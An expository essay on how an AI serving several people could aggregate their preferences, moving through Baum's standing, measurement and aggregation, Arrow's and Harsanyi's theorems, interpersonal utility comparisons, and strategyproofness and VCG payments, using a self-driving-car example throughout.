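# Whose values an AI should aggregate, when people's utilities can be manipulated or measured in different ways

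## What it means for an AI to add up people's preferences

An AI system that acts for more than one person needs a way to turn what those people want into one decision. Economists, philosophers and political scientists study this task as social choice, mostly with voters and governments in mind. Since the early 2000s, writers on AI have proposed that a machine learn what people value, combine what it has learned, and act on the result. One problem is that people's preferences do not come in a shared unit, so somebody has to choose how much weight each person's wishes get. The other is that once a rule for weighing them exists, people can gain by manipulating whatever it measures.

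Suppose Ann is riding in a self-driving car and wants to reach work quickly. Bob lives beside the road and wants the car to go slower, since it would use less energy and pollute less. The car can drive at only one speed, so it can't fully satisfy both. Seth Baum (2020) discusses a version of this case in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, and cites an estimate that an autonomous vehicle's energy efficiency per mile varies by 13% depending on its programming, which adds up to a great deal of energy over a worldwide fleet.

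### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum objects to the common proposal that ethical AI should follow the values of society, arguing that society has no single set of values for a machine to find. The values it finds depend on three decisions by its designers, which he calls standing, measurement and aggregation. Different decisions can make the same self-driving car behave in opposite ways.

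Standing is the question of whose preferences count. If the car learns its habits from its riders, Ann has standing, Bob has none, and the car goes fast. Even if Bob is included, the designer must still decide whether to count other groups. Children under 15 make up about a quarter of humanity, and elections routinely exclude them. People not yet born will live with the pollution, and nobody can ask them about it. Baum also considers animals, ecosystems and AI systems, and asks whether to leave out people with vicious aims, which would require the designer to identify them.

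Once the designer knows whose preferences count, they must decide how to measure them. Suppose Ann always drives fast but writes in a questionnaire that everyone, herself included, ought to drive slowly. A car will speed if it learns her preferences from her driving, but not if it learns them from the questionnaire. Both methods are technically simple, and each arguably captures her real view. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses. The annual rates ranged from −6%, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which it does not matter at all, and much of the spread seems to come from the method of measurement. Some writers would rather measure what people would want after more thought. Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), for example, an AI would do what people would agree on wanting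 if they knew more and had thought longer. Baum doubts that more thought always gives better answers, citing the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned his way to the view that humans should stop having children.

Aggregation is any rule that turns many people's preferences into one ranking or one choice. Majority voting is a familiar example, but it gives a tie when two people disagree, and with three people it can fail to produce a winner. Suppose one passenger ranks three routes A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every route loses to some other. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. One solution is to ask how strongly each passenger feels, so that an intense preference can outweigh two mild ones. But this requires comparing strength of feeling between people,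 and some people hold values that they refuse to trade for anything, which an AI might treat as infinitely strong preferences on both sides of a dispute.

Baum thinks the designers cannot leave all this to the AI, because a process that decides who votes needs voters to begin with. American women, for example, got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, follows Baum and concludes that social choice procedures seem unable to settle the deeper questions of standing, measurement and aggregation.

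Designers can make these decisions without noticing. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever wrote to it, so the users who wrote most had the most say, and they taught it obscenities. Baum sees no sign that Microsoft meant this as an ethical rule, but it had the effect of one. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, likewise observe that work on aligning AI with human values tends to aggregate across people, often implicitly. Some current work is more deliberate, such as *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which comes from a project on aggregating safety preferences for AI systems, with funding from the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British public funder.

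### Utility functions and their free scale

The usual way to write down strength of preference is a utility function: a set of numbers that represents one person's preferences, including preferences between gambles. Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry on a website about mathematics and AI alignment, explains it with ice cream. Let no ice cream have utility 0, vanilla 5 and chocolate 8. To value a gamble, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add the results:

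- an even chance of chocolate or nothing: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4
- vanilla for certain: 5
- a 70% chance of chocolate, otherwise nothing: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 0 = 5.6

Someone with this utility function takes the certain vanilla over the even chance, and the 70% chance over the certain vanilla.

The numbers represent only those choices. Doubling every utility gives the three options scores of 8, 10 and 11.2, and adding 5 to every utility instead gives 9, 10 and 10.6. The order is the same each time, so the person chooses the same things. In general, if *u* is a utility function, then *au* + *b* represents the same preferences for any constant *b* and any positive *a*, because a gamble worth *v* on the old scale is worth *av* + *b* on the new one. The ratio between gaps also stays the same. The step from vanilla to chocolate is 3 and the step from nothing to vanilla is 5, so the first is 60% of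 the second on every such scale.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave utility theory its modern form in the 1940s. If a person's preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms of consistency, a utility function represents them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* states this result and adds that the function is unique only up to the choice of zero point and unit. Celsius and Fahrenheit also differ only in their zero point and unit. We can work out the conversion between them by comparing two thermometers in the same water, but there is no agreed way to convert between two people's utilities.

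In the car example, Ann's utility function puts fast driving 10 units above slow driving, and Bob's puts slow driving 6 units above fast. The sum favors fast driving by 4 units, so the car drives fast. Doubling Bob's scale changes none of the choices he would make, between the two speeds or between any gambles on them, but it raises his preference for slow driving to 12 units. Slow driving now wins by 12 to 10, and the car slows down.

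It is easy to see how far this goes. Multiply Ann's numbers by *a* and Bob's by *b*, both positive. The total for X exceeds the total for Y by

10*a* − 6*b*,

so the car drives fast if *b*/*a* is below 5/3 and slowly if it is above. Nothing that Ann or Bob chooses for themselves fixes that ratio. Constants added to either function drop out, since they raise X and Y by the same amount. The multipliers stay, and in effect they are the weights of the two people. Had Ann and Bob both preferred X, no choice of multipliers would have changed the result. The scale matters only where people disagree, which is where the car needed a rule in the first place.

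The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* makes the same point in terms of which numerical statements are meaningful. If each person's utility function can have its own multiplier, we can say that Ann's gain from X is twice her gain from something else, but not that it is larger than Bob's loss. If everyone's function must share one multiplier, we can also compare Ann's gain with Bob's loss, and the sum ranks the options the same way whatever the multiplier is. Adding utilities therefore requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgment that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's loss. Utility theory alone does not supply one. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recounts that von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that the numerical character of their utilities had any normative significance. John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem gives an argument for adding utilities,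 but it does not determine the weights either.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) admits that there is no rigorous basis for simply adding people's utilities, but argues that an AI that cannot combine them can serve only one person. It proposes making everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1. This is an example of normalisation, which means putting everyone's utility function on one scale before adding. If the car had only two speeds to choose from, Ann's and Bob's preferences would each count for one unit, and the two speeds would tie.

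### Satisfying preferences and promoting welfare

So far the car has tried to give people what they want. It could instead try to promote their welfare, or how well their lives go. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, notes that people do not always value what is good for them and may also value other things. Bob may want slow cars for the sake of strangers in another country. Slowing the car would then satisfy his preference but do little for his welfare. Or he may have lived beside the road so long that he no longer minds the fumes. A rule that counts preferences would then give his side very little weight, but a rule that counts welfare would still include the damage to his lungs.

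Public bodies already use measures of both kinds, and Eckersley gives two examples in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. The US Environmental Protection Agency values a reduction in the risk of death by what people would pay to avoid similar risks. Britain's National Health Service counts the years of life that a treatment saves, weighted by their quality. Applied person by person, the two measures could easily give different results for Ann and Bob. If Ann is rich, she can offer a lot of money for ten minutes that she hardly needs. Her willingness to pay would then indicate a strong preference, even though the ten minutes would add almost nothing to a count of healthy years.

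How one defines welfare also affects how far one can compare people. If welfare is felt happiness, comparisons are hard to justify because only the person who feels it has direct access to it. If welfare is getting what one wants, one could compare people by treating each person's most preferred outcome as equal to everyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether that is fair, since someone content with cheap food and someone satisfied only by caviar would count as equally well off when each has the meal they want. Measures based on resources, or on what people are able to do, avoid some of these problems, but somebody other than Ann and Bob then decides what is good for them.

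Most current work on AI focuses on people's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this outlook "preferentist". One of its four theses is that an AI serving several people should maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences. They include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in this outlook. RLHF trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, usually choices between two answers, on the assumption that a numerical reward can model the preferences behind those choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the combined preferences may not reflect people's welfare or what is morally acceptable. They propose that the people affected agree on standards for each kind of AI system, according to its role. Designers would then measure something different, but someone would still have to decide whose agreement counts.

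### Four ways to gain weight

Suppose the designers have settled all of this. Ann and Bob both have standing. The car measures their preferences as 10 and 6 and adds them, so Bob loses. He can still change the result in four ways without touching the software.

Misreporting is the simplest form of manipulation. Bob says his preference is 12 units when it is 6, and the car slows down. Voters do something similar when they abandon a favourite who cannot win, which economists call tactical voting. Bob can also fool a car that watches behaviour instead of asking, by acting distressed whenever it passes.

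Bob might also change his actual preferences (preference self-modification). If he dwells on the traffic until he really does mind it twice as much, an accurate reading of his preferences gives 12, so a lie detector would not help. The effect depends on the measure. Doubling the numbers on Bob's scale only changed the notation, but here his preference has become stronger, and a rule that responds to intensity will reward him for it. Baum's 2024 survey of manipulation gives tactical voting as its example of people altering their own measured values, but notes elsewhere that someone could manipulate an AI built to increase happiness by altering the capacity for happiness.

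Bob's third option is to change the number of people who count. One more neighbour with his preferences would make the total 12 against 10. Baum lists much worse historical examples, such as forced sterilisation and fertility policies that aim to keep one group in the majority. He also imagines two countries. One builds a powerful AI that follows the values of everyone alive. The other spends its money on weapons and kills the first country's population, so the AI then follows the killers' values. If AI systems also count, adding more of them may only require copying software onto new hardware.

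The last way to manipulate the aggregate is to change other people's preferences. If Bob persuades Ann that ten minutes are not worth much, and her preference falls from 10 units to 5, his 6 units outweigh hers. Baum includes propaganda and forced assimilation here, as well as the teaching of ethics and ordinary public argument, because he uses "manipulation" for any action that shifts the aggregate in the direction the actor wants. Some of these actions are plainly good, so a designer who wants to block only the bad ones needs a standard for telling them apart. Baum argues that this standard cannot come from society's aggregate values, because it helps determine what those values are. An AI system that learns what people want while influencing what they see and read may also change Ann's preference.

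## Why people's choices do not settle how much each counts (from 1932)

Around 1930 most English economists thought they could compare people's gains, at least where money was concerned. They reasoned that people value an extra pound less the more income they have, so a pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Moving it from rich to poor would therefore raise total satisfaction, as long as production did not suffer. Lionel Robbins, an economist in London, attacked this argument in 1932 in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*.

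Robbins did not dispute the claim about one person's income, but he objected to extending it to comparisons between people. If we disagree about whether a man prefers bread to beer at certain prices, we can ask him, or offer him both and see which he chooses. But if we disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking them may not help, because each may say that he gets more. A blood test would not measure their satisfaction, and neither man can observe the other's mind.

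Robbins imagined someone who claims to get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as people of a lower caste. We could not show that the claim was false, even if we called it hateful and pointed to the strife it causes. We also could not show that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, which Western democracies assume when they set taxes, much as their courts assume that people are equally responsible for what they do. Robbins was willing to accept that assumption for convenience or on ethical grounds, as long as nobody presented it as a scientific finding. Mises Wire quotes his later explanation that he only wanted economists who say a transfer has increased welfare to state that this depends on people having equal capacities for satisfaction.

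On Robbins's view, the designers of the self-driving car can observe what Ann and Bob each prefer, but they cannot observe whether Ann's 10 units are more than Bob's 6.

Kenneth Arrow took the same view in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) and built a theory that never makes the comparison. In his framework, an aggregation rule takes one ranking of the options from each person and returns one ranking for the group. These rankings don't show how strongly anyone prefers one option to another, so a car that follows such a rule must treat Ann and Bob the same way whether she cares far more or far less than he does.

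Arrow then set four conditions. The rule must give a consistent ranking whatever rankings people hold. If everyone prefers X to Y, the group must too. How the group ranks X and Y may depend only on how its members rank those two. No one person may get their way on every pair of options regardless of what the others prefer. He proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three options. Majority voting breaks the first condition, as in the example of the three passengers and three routes.

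### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi kept the numbers that Arrow had left out. In 1955 he asked how a group's ranking of gambles must relate to its members' rankings, if all of them are consistent. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states his premises for a fixed population:

- Each person's ranking of gambles obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
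- The overall ranking, which orders gambles from better to worse for the group, obeys them too.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Harsanyi derived from these premises that the overall ranking follows a weighted sum of people's utilities. We can see why without the full proof. A gamble gives Ann some expected utility *A* and Bob some expected utility *B*. If two gambles give Ann the same *A* and Bob the same *B*, both people are indifferent between them, so by the third premise the gambles are equally good overall. The overall value *W* therefore depends only on *A* and *B*.

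Now toss a coin to decide which of two gambles Ann and Bob will face. Expected utilities average, so the toss gives each of them a utility halfway between what the two gambles would give. *W* must also lie halfway, because the overall ranking obeys the same axioms. The same holds for a biased coin, whatever its odds. Only a linear function behaves like this, so

*W* = *aA* + *bB* + *c*.

The constant *c* makes no difference to the ranking, and the third premise makes *a* and *b* positive.

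A rule that multiplies people's utilities can rank one option above another even when everyone is indifferent between them. Suppose that outcome P gives Ann a utility of 1 and Bob 0, Q gives Ann 0 and Bob 1, and R gives each of them ½. A coin toss between P and Q gives each an expected utility of ½, so both are indifferent between the toss and R. Under the rule, R scores ¼. P and Q each score 0, so the toss has an expected score of 0 and ranks below R.

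Some people will think multiplying utilities gives the right answer here, since R leaves nobody with nothing. As Greaves notes, anyone who values equality for its own sake has a reason to reject the third premise. Peter Diamond questioned the second in 1967. If P and Q are equally good, the axioms imply that a coin toss between them is no better than choosing P, yet the toss gives Bob a chance. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont objected that people are authorities on their own tastes but not on the facts. Ann and Bob might both favour a gamble only because each is wrong about the odds in a different way.

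The three premises do not determine *a* and *b*. Ranking gambles by the weighted sum satisfies all three for any positive *a* and *b*, so the car can still go fast or slowly, depending on the weight given to Bob. Harsanyi presented his result as a plain sum, but this is only a matter of notation, because we can multiply Bob's utility function by *b* in advance and then leave *b* out of the formula. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, accepts that he established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Later versions of the theorem get equal weights by adding a premise of anonymity, under which it makes no difference who has which utility. But we can swap Ann's 10 with Bob's 6 only if the two numbers are already on a common scale.

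### Is it a sum of welfare?

Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection. Utilitarians want the greatest total of welfare, and Harsanyi's numbers come from rankings of gambles. These need not agree. Imagine three possible lives, with welfare of 0, 36 and 100, and suppose that Ann and Bob are both cautious people whose utilities for these lives are the square roots, 0, 6 and 10. The utilities put the lives in the right order. But compare a policy that gives Ann 100 and Bob 0 with one that gives each of them 36:

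| | Ann 100, Bob 0 | 36 each |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of welfare | 100 | 72 |
| Sum of utilities | 10 | 12 |

A utilitarian would choose the first policy, but Harsanyi's equally weighted sum is higher under the second. On this view, Harsanyi has shown that overall good is a sum, but not that it is a sum of welfare.

Greaves replies that the objection assumes an exact quantity of welfare that nobody had defined. She gives the example of moving cubic packages through doorways. Everyone can see which of two packages is bigger, but whether a package "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide depends on whether "twice as big" means twice the side, twice the face or twice the volume. She tentatively suggests that the word "well-being" was similarly inexact before decision theory. The early utilitarians could rank lives, but their use of the word did not determine exactly how much better one life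 was than another. Harsanyi chose one way to make it exact, much as physicists after Einstein could decide that "mass" would mean rest mass. On this view, he did not confuse utility with welfare, because there was no other exact measure of welfare.

Sen was content to rely on introspection for the size of welfare gaps, and saw no need to infer them from anyone's behaviour. Someone who feels sure, without thinking about gambles, that one year of their life was twice as great an improvement as another will probably agree with him. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* traces part of the trouble to the word "utility", which seems to have meant usefulness before economists used it for satisfaction.

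This dispute matters less to the designer of an AI system than the one about weights. Whatever we call the numbers, Harsanyi's premises rank the two policies in the table once we have *a* and *b*, but not before. Greaves doesn't help us find *a* and *b*, because she grants the objection and sets it aside.

### What a rule can do with more information

Sen's work also showed a way around Arrow's theorem. Arrow had restricted the information a rule may use, and in 1970 Sen examined what relaxing that restriction makes possible. He proved that the impossibility remains even if the rule may use the size of each person's gains on that person's own scale, as long as it may not compare one person's scale with another's.

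There are two main ways to compare people's utilities, which *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* calls comparisons of levels and of differences. A comparison of levels shows whether Bob is worse off beside a fast road than Ann is in a slow car. A rule can then favour whoever is worst off, so if Bob is poor and ill, the car may slow down for him even though Ann has more to gain. A comparison of differences shows whether Ann gains more from speed than Bob loses, and a rule needs this information to add up gains and losses. With both comparisons, a designer could total the gains and losses and still check who ends up worst off.

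These comparisons can be rough. Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans, which most people can answer without an exact scale. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) describes how Sen turned this into a rule that allows a range of weights and ranks one option above another only if it is better under every weighting in the range. The car should go fast if *b*/*a* is below 5/3, so it should go fast if we are confident that Bob's unit is worth between half and one and a half times Ann's. If Bob's unit might be worth three times as much, the rule doesn't settle how fast the car should go.

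Pivato argues that rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to move money from the very rich to the destitute, or to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a plague. This is a good answer to anyone who concludes from Robbins that we can compare nothing. It helps less with Ann and Bob, who are both fairly comfortable and mildly annoyed, and an AI that serves many people will meet many cases like theirs. Someone also has to choose the range, and the high-caste man in Robbins's story would choose a different one.

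### Measures from outside

To get an exact weight, the designers have to use something besides the choices Ann and Bob make for themselves. One candidate is the smallest difference a person can notice. Francis Edgeworth proposed in the nineteenth century to treat each barely noticeable increase in pleasure as one unit, the same for everybody, and Yew-Kwang Ng revived the idea in the 1970s. Suppose Bob can't tell 60 decibels of traffic from 61, or 61 from 62, but can tell 60 from 62. Standard utility theory ignores such thresholds. *Weighted utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the market* points out that once we include them, a person's utility function becomes almost unique, because the threshold supplies the missing unit. If fast and slow driving are four noticeable steps apart for Ann and nine for Bob, the car slows down when each step counts equally.

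This measure assumes that each person's smallest noticeable change matters equally, so it favours people who notice finer differences. It is hard to see why they should have more say, since someone who can hear every change in the traffic may not mind the noise much. *Weighted utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the market* claims only that comparisons of utility between people are meaningful, and leaves open whether anyone ought to rely on them. Ng (1997) goes further and argues that economists should return to using happiness, amounts of utility and comparisons of utility between people.

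Comparing people by willingness to pay assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone, which favours the rich. Suppose Ann would pay $40 a month for fast driving and Bob would pay $8 for slow driving, so Ann wins. If she earns ten times what he does, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, Bob's $8 is worth as much as $80 of Ann's, and he wins. This correction seems fair, but Robbins rejected the inference it relies on, that because one person values extra money less as they grow richer, a richer person values it less than a poorer one.

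Harsanyi suggested that we imagine being the people concerned and ask, for example, whether we would rather be Ann in a fast car, with Ann's tastes, or Bob beside a quiet road, with Bob's tastes. Philosophers call the answers extended preferences, and we can use gambles to measure their strength. If an observer prefers an even chance of being Ann or Bob in a world of fast cars to the same chance in a world of slow ones, she has in effect judged that Ann's gain from fast cars is larger than Bob's loss. Harsanyi thought that a moral judgment is what someone would prefer if they had an equal chance of being anybody, and he derived a sum of utilities from this as well. John Rawls used a similar thought experiment and concluded that people would choose to protect whoever is worst off.

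Observers may disagree. A commuter might pick the fast world and an asthmatic the slow one, so the measure tends to favour people whose lives the observer finds easy to imagine. Pivato thinks we are better at imagining other lives than sceptics allow. A woman who judges that she enjoys the piano more now than she did as a teenager is comparing two different minds, and so is anyone considering therapy that will change them. He proposes to start from such comparisons between similar minds and link them into longer chains. Even if observers agreed, that might not settle the matter. Narens and Luce (1983) argue that people can agree about whose preference is stronger even when the utilities are not comparable.

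### Asking people how satisfied they are

A simpler method would be to ask Ann and Bob to rate their satisfaction from 0 to 100 at each speed, and have the car add up the ratings. This assumes that the same number means the same thing to both of them. Whether it does is one of three standing doubts about such data listed in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025). Ann and Bob may also be rating different things. Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Happiness Data Mean*, point out that studies differ over whether an answer covers a moment or a lifetime, and whether it includes the respondent's family. Ratings also disadvantage people who have got used to hardship. In Pivato's example, a happy slave feels better than a spoiled, self-pitying millionaire.

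Researchers can measure at least some of the difference in how people use the numbers on a rating scale. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) asked American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to rate 33 aspects of their lives on a slider from 0 to 100. They used the same slider for 18 calibration questions, each of which should have the same right answer for everyone. Nine were visual, such as how dark a grey circle is. The other nine described a situation, such as how well someone remembers things, and asked people to rate it as if it were their own. Between June and December 2022, 5,970 people completed the survey, and 3,358 of them answered the demographic questions and passed the quality checks.

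If one person rates every circle higher than another does, the difference presumably comes from how they use the slider. Benjamin and colleagues found that two numbers per person describe most of it. A shift, *α*, moves all of someone's answers up or down, and a stretch, *β*, spreads them out or squeezes them together. Leaving out random error, the rating that a person gives is roughly

60 + *α* + *β*(*w* − 60),

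where *w* is the rating that people would give on average to the same state. The standard deviation of the shift was about 8 points. The stretch averaged 1, and for 95% of people it lay between 0.4 and 1.6. Take two people without any shift, both in a state that the average person would rate 80. With a stretch of 0.4 the answer is 68, and with 1.6 it is 92.

When a rule adds ratings, only the stretch matters, because it acts as a weight, like *a* and *b* in the car example. If Bob is at the upper end of that range and Ann at the lower, an equal change in their lives moves his rating four times as far as hers. Adding raw ratings therefore gives more weight to people who use the whole scale, and a far smaller difference in stretch would be enough to change the car's speed.

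The correction barely changed the estimated links between life satisfaction and income, marriage or unemployment, but it changed several of the links with anxiety. It also reduced the variance in well-being between people by more than half, though about four fifths of that fall came from removing random error in the answers and only one fifth from adjusting for differences in scale use. Benjamin and colleagues also had people rate their own height on the slider and give it in feet and inches. With both measures standardised, the correction raised the slope between them from 0.49 to 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match.

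Even so, the car cannot use this method to decide how much weight to give Bob. With 18 calibration questions, the estimate of any one person's stretch is still so noisy that Benjamin and colleagues advise against correcting individual scores. They correct averages and other statistics for whole groups instead. Age, income and the other traits they recorded are little help in estimating a person's stretch, since they explain only 14% of its variation. The respondents were also younger and better educated than Americans in general. Kaiser (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being"*, calls the method a major innovation but wants more diverse and reliable samples.

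Even with better samples, two people can't both observe Bob's satisfaction the way they can both look at a circle. The correction assumes that he uses numbers for his own life as he uses them for circles and imagined situations, and it puts his answers on a common scale of reporting. Benjamin and colleagues avoid calling the result "true" well-being because that would take further philosophical assumptions, so Robbins could have accepted all their findings.

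*Measuring the Unmeasurable* tests a related worry, that equal steps on a satisfaction scale may not represent equal steps in well-being. It replicated over 40,000 estimates from more than 80 papers. Under different interpretations of the scale, whether something raises or lowers satisfaction mostly stayed the same, but how much it matters relative to other things often changed. An AI that weighs Ann's gains against Bob's losses needs the relative sizes.

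### Hausman's argument

The philosopher Daniel Hausman thought Robbins had reached a correct conclusion for the wrong reasons. In his 1995 article, Hausman treats a preference as satisfied when the world is as the person wants it to be, whatever the person feels, and asks how we could tell that one person's preferences are better satisfied than another's. *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, an online summary that Hausman has called accurate, starts from rankings alone. These let us match only three positions between people: the top, the bottom and somewhere in between. If Ann and Bob both have something in between, we can't tell from their rankings who is doing better. Hausman adds that appealing to fairness or equality would not help, because it adds no positions to match.

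Utility functions help us compare how well people's preferences are satisfied only if the functions are bounded. If they have no upper or lower limit, Ann and Bob are both infinitely far from the top and from the bottom, and neither is closer. If both functions are bounded, Hausman thinks the only correct way to compare them is the zero-one rule, which puts each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. If Ann is then at 0.7 and Bob at 0.6, her preferences are better satisfied than his.

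But Hausman did not think this rule measures how well people's lives are going. Suppose Bob wants only a quiet street and has one, while Ann dreams of ruling a country and has only good health, a good job and a fast car. The rule puts Bob at 1 and Ann perhaps at 0.2, so a policy of helping the worst off would have to help Ann. He considered such comparisons unfair and concluded that well-being cannot be the satisfaction of preferences.

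Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a critical note on the article, argues that the article does not show that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare preferences. She also questions whether we should reject an account of well-being because it leads to unacceptable comparisons, since the same test would undermine other plausible accounts. A designer could in any case adopt the zero-one rule as a convention, as Robbins's democracies adopt equal capacity for satisfaction. The designer would then have to decide which outcomes count as Ann's best and worst, and her ten minutes will carry much less weight if the possible outcomes include ruling a country.

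## Lying about preferences to gain weight (from 1973)

Suppose the car's designers stop trying to measure whose feelings are stronger and adopt the zero-one rule as a convention. Everyone scores each option from 0 (their worst) to 1 (their best), and the car picks the one with the highest total. The car can now go at three speeds, fast (A), moderate (B) and slow (C), and a third person, Cy, rides with Ann.

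| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cy | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1 |

If everyone is honest, the car drives at moderate speed. But if Ann gives B a 0 instead of 0.6, B's total falls to 1.5 and A wins with 1.9. By her true preferences, the outcome is now worth 1 to her instead of 0.6. The fixed range stops her from claiming to care ten times as much as Bob, but she can still gain by lowering her middle score. Bob loses 0.5 and Cy loses 0.1, so together they lose more than Ann gains.

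Bob may anticipate this and raise his score for B from 0.5 to 1, which gives B 2 points, so it beats A again. Each person's best report then depends on what they expect the others to report, and the designers can no longer tell from the scores how anyone feels. A strategyproof rule would avoid this, because nobody could gain by misreporting, whatever the others did. With two options, majority voting is such a rule, since voting for the option you like less can only help it win.

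### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

With three or more options it gets much harder. Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured as much in 1961. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved it in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975. Their theorem covers any voting rule that meets three conditions:

- The rule picks one winner, without using chance.
- At least three options can win.
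- People may rank the options in any order.

If such a rule is strategyproof, it is a dictatorship: there is one fixed person whose favourite always wins.

One way to prove this is to use the voting rule to build a group ranking of the kind Arrow had studied. Suppose X wins under a strategyproof rule. If Ann changes her report without moving any option from below X to above it, X must still win. Suppose Y won instead. If her old ranking put Y above X, she would have gained by switching to the new report. Otherwise both rankings put X above Y, and someone whose true ranking was the new one would gain by submitting the old one. Either way someone gains by lying, which contradicts the assumption that the rule is strategyproof.

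To compare X and Y for the group, we move both to the top of everyone's ranking, keep each person's order between them, and see which wins. By the previous step, the result depends only on how people rank X against Y, and X wins if everyone prefers it. The group ranking also can't be circular. If we put X, Y and Z at the top of everyone's ranking, one of them wins, say X. X still wins if we move Y or Z further down, so it beats each of them in a pair, but in a circle each of the three would lose to one of the others. The group ranking therefore meets Arrow's first three conditions. By his theorem it must break the fourth, so one person's preference decides every pair, and that person's favourite wins every vote.

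Sen had shown that a rule can escape Arrow's theorem if it may compare the strength of people's preferences, but this doesn't stop people from lying. Suppose Ann's ranking is the same whether she gives B a score of 0.6 or 0.3, but the two scores lead to different winners. She prefers one of those winners, so she will report the score that elects it. A strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance must therefore ignore how strongly she feels and respond only to her ranking.

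Restricting the preferences people can have does help. Ann, Bob and Cy each have a favourite speed and like other speeds less the further they are from it. The car could ask for their favourites and take the middle one, which is B. Ann can't pull the result towards A. Her favourite is already faster than the middle one, so naming an even faster speed would change nothing, and naming a slower one could only make the car slower. This median rule is strategyproof, and nobody is a dictator. But it works because speeds lie along a line, and what people want from an AI system usually can't be arranged that way.

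### Drawing lots

Letting a rule use chance helps less than one would hope. Gibbard showed in 1977 that every strategyproof rule that turns rankings into lotteries is a mixture of rules under which one person's report determines the outcome and rules that allow only a fixed pair of options. If we also require that an option wins whenever everyone likes it best, the only rule left is random dictatorship, which draws one person, with probabilities fixed in advance, and chooses that person's favourite. Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that the same is true when people report utility functions instead of rankings.

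In the car example, random dictatorship with equal chances gives each speed a probability of one third. The expected total is 1.67, compared with 2.1 for moderate speed. The car could instead draw two of the three speeds at random and hold a majority vote between them. B would win two of the three possible votes and A the other, for an expected total of 2.03. That is close to 2.1, but even a speed that everyone liked best would lose whenever it wasn't drawn. With thousands of possible answers, an AI system that voted on a random pair would almost never give a good one.

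Random dictatorship never chooses an option that is nobody's favourite, even if everyone likes it almost as much as their own favourite. Gibbard thought the method "leaves too much to chance".

### Charging for influence

Payments can remove the incentive to lie in more cases. William Vickrey (1961), Edward Clarke (1971) and Theodore Groves (1973) developed a rule, now called VCG after them, which picks the option with the highest total and charges each person the amount by which their report reduces the others' total. Suppose one point is worth one dollar to everybody. If Ann lies and gets A, Bob and Cy receive 0.9 points between them. Without her report, the car would have chosen B, which is worth 1.5 points to them, so Ann pays $0.60. Her lie gained her only 0.4 points, so she would have done better to tell the truth and pay nothing.

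This works in general because what each person has left after paying equals their own value for the outcome, plus the value the others report for it, minus an amount they can't influence. They want that sum to be as high as possible, and the rule maximizes it if they report truthfully.

VCG solves the incentive problem by assuming an answer to how people's utilities should be compared. *Inference Auctions* (2026), which applies VCG charges to users of a shared AI service, states that truthful bidding is the best strategy for people with quasilinear utility. Their utility is the value of the outcome minus what they pay, so a dollar is worth the same to them however much they have. Adding up the bids then favours the rich, like any other measure based on willingness to pay.

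VCG also collects money that can't simply be refunded, because refunds can reward lying. Even when all three people are honest, Bob pays $0.30, because without him the car would have gone fast. If Ann received half of that, she could gain by lowering her score for B to 0.5. B would still win, but Bob's charge would rise to $0.40 and Ann's share would rise from $0.15 to $0.20. *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (2026) gives an auction example in which three bidders value an item at 9, 6 and 1, and the mechanism collects a surplus of 6. It proposes balancing the budget by leaving bidders unsure which of several payment rules will apply. VCG also protects only against people who lie alone. If two people exaggerate together, neither may have to pay, because removing just one of them wouldn't change the outcome.

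### Teaching a shared assistant

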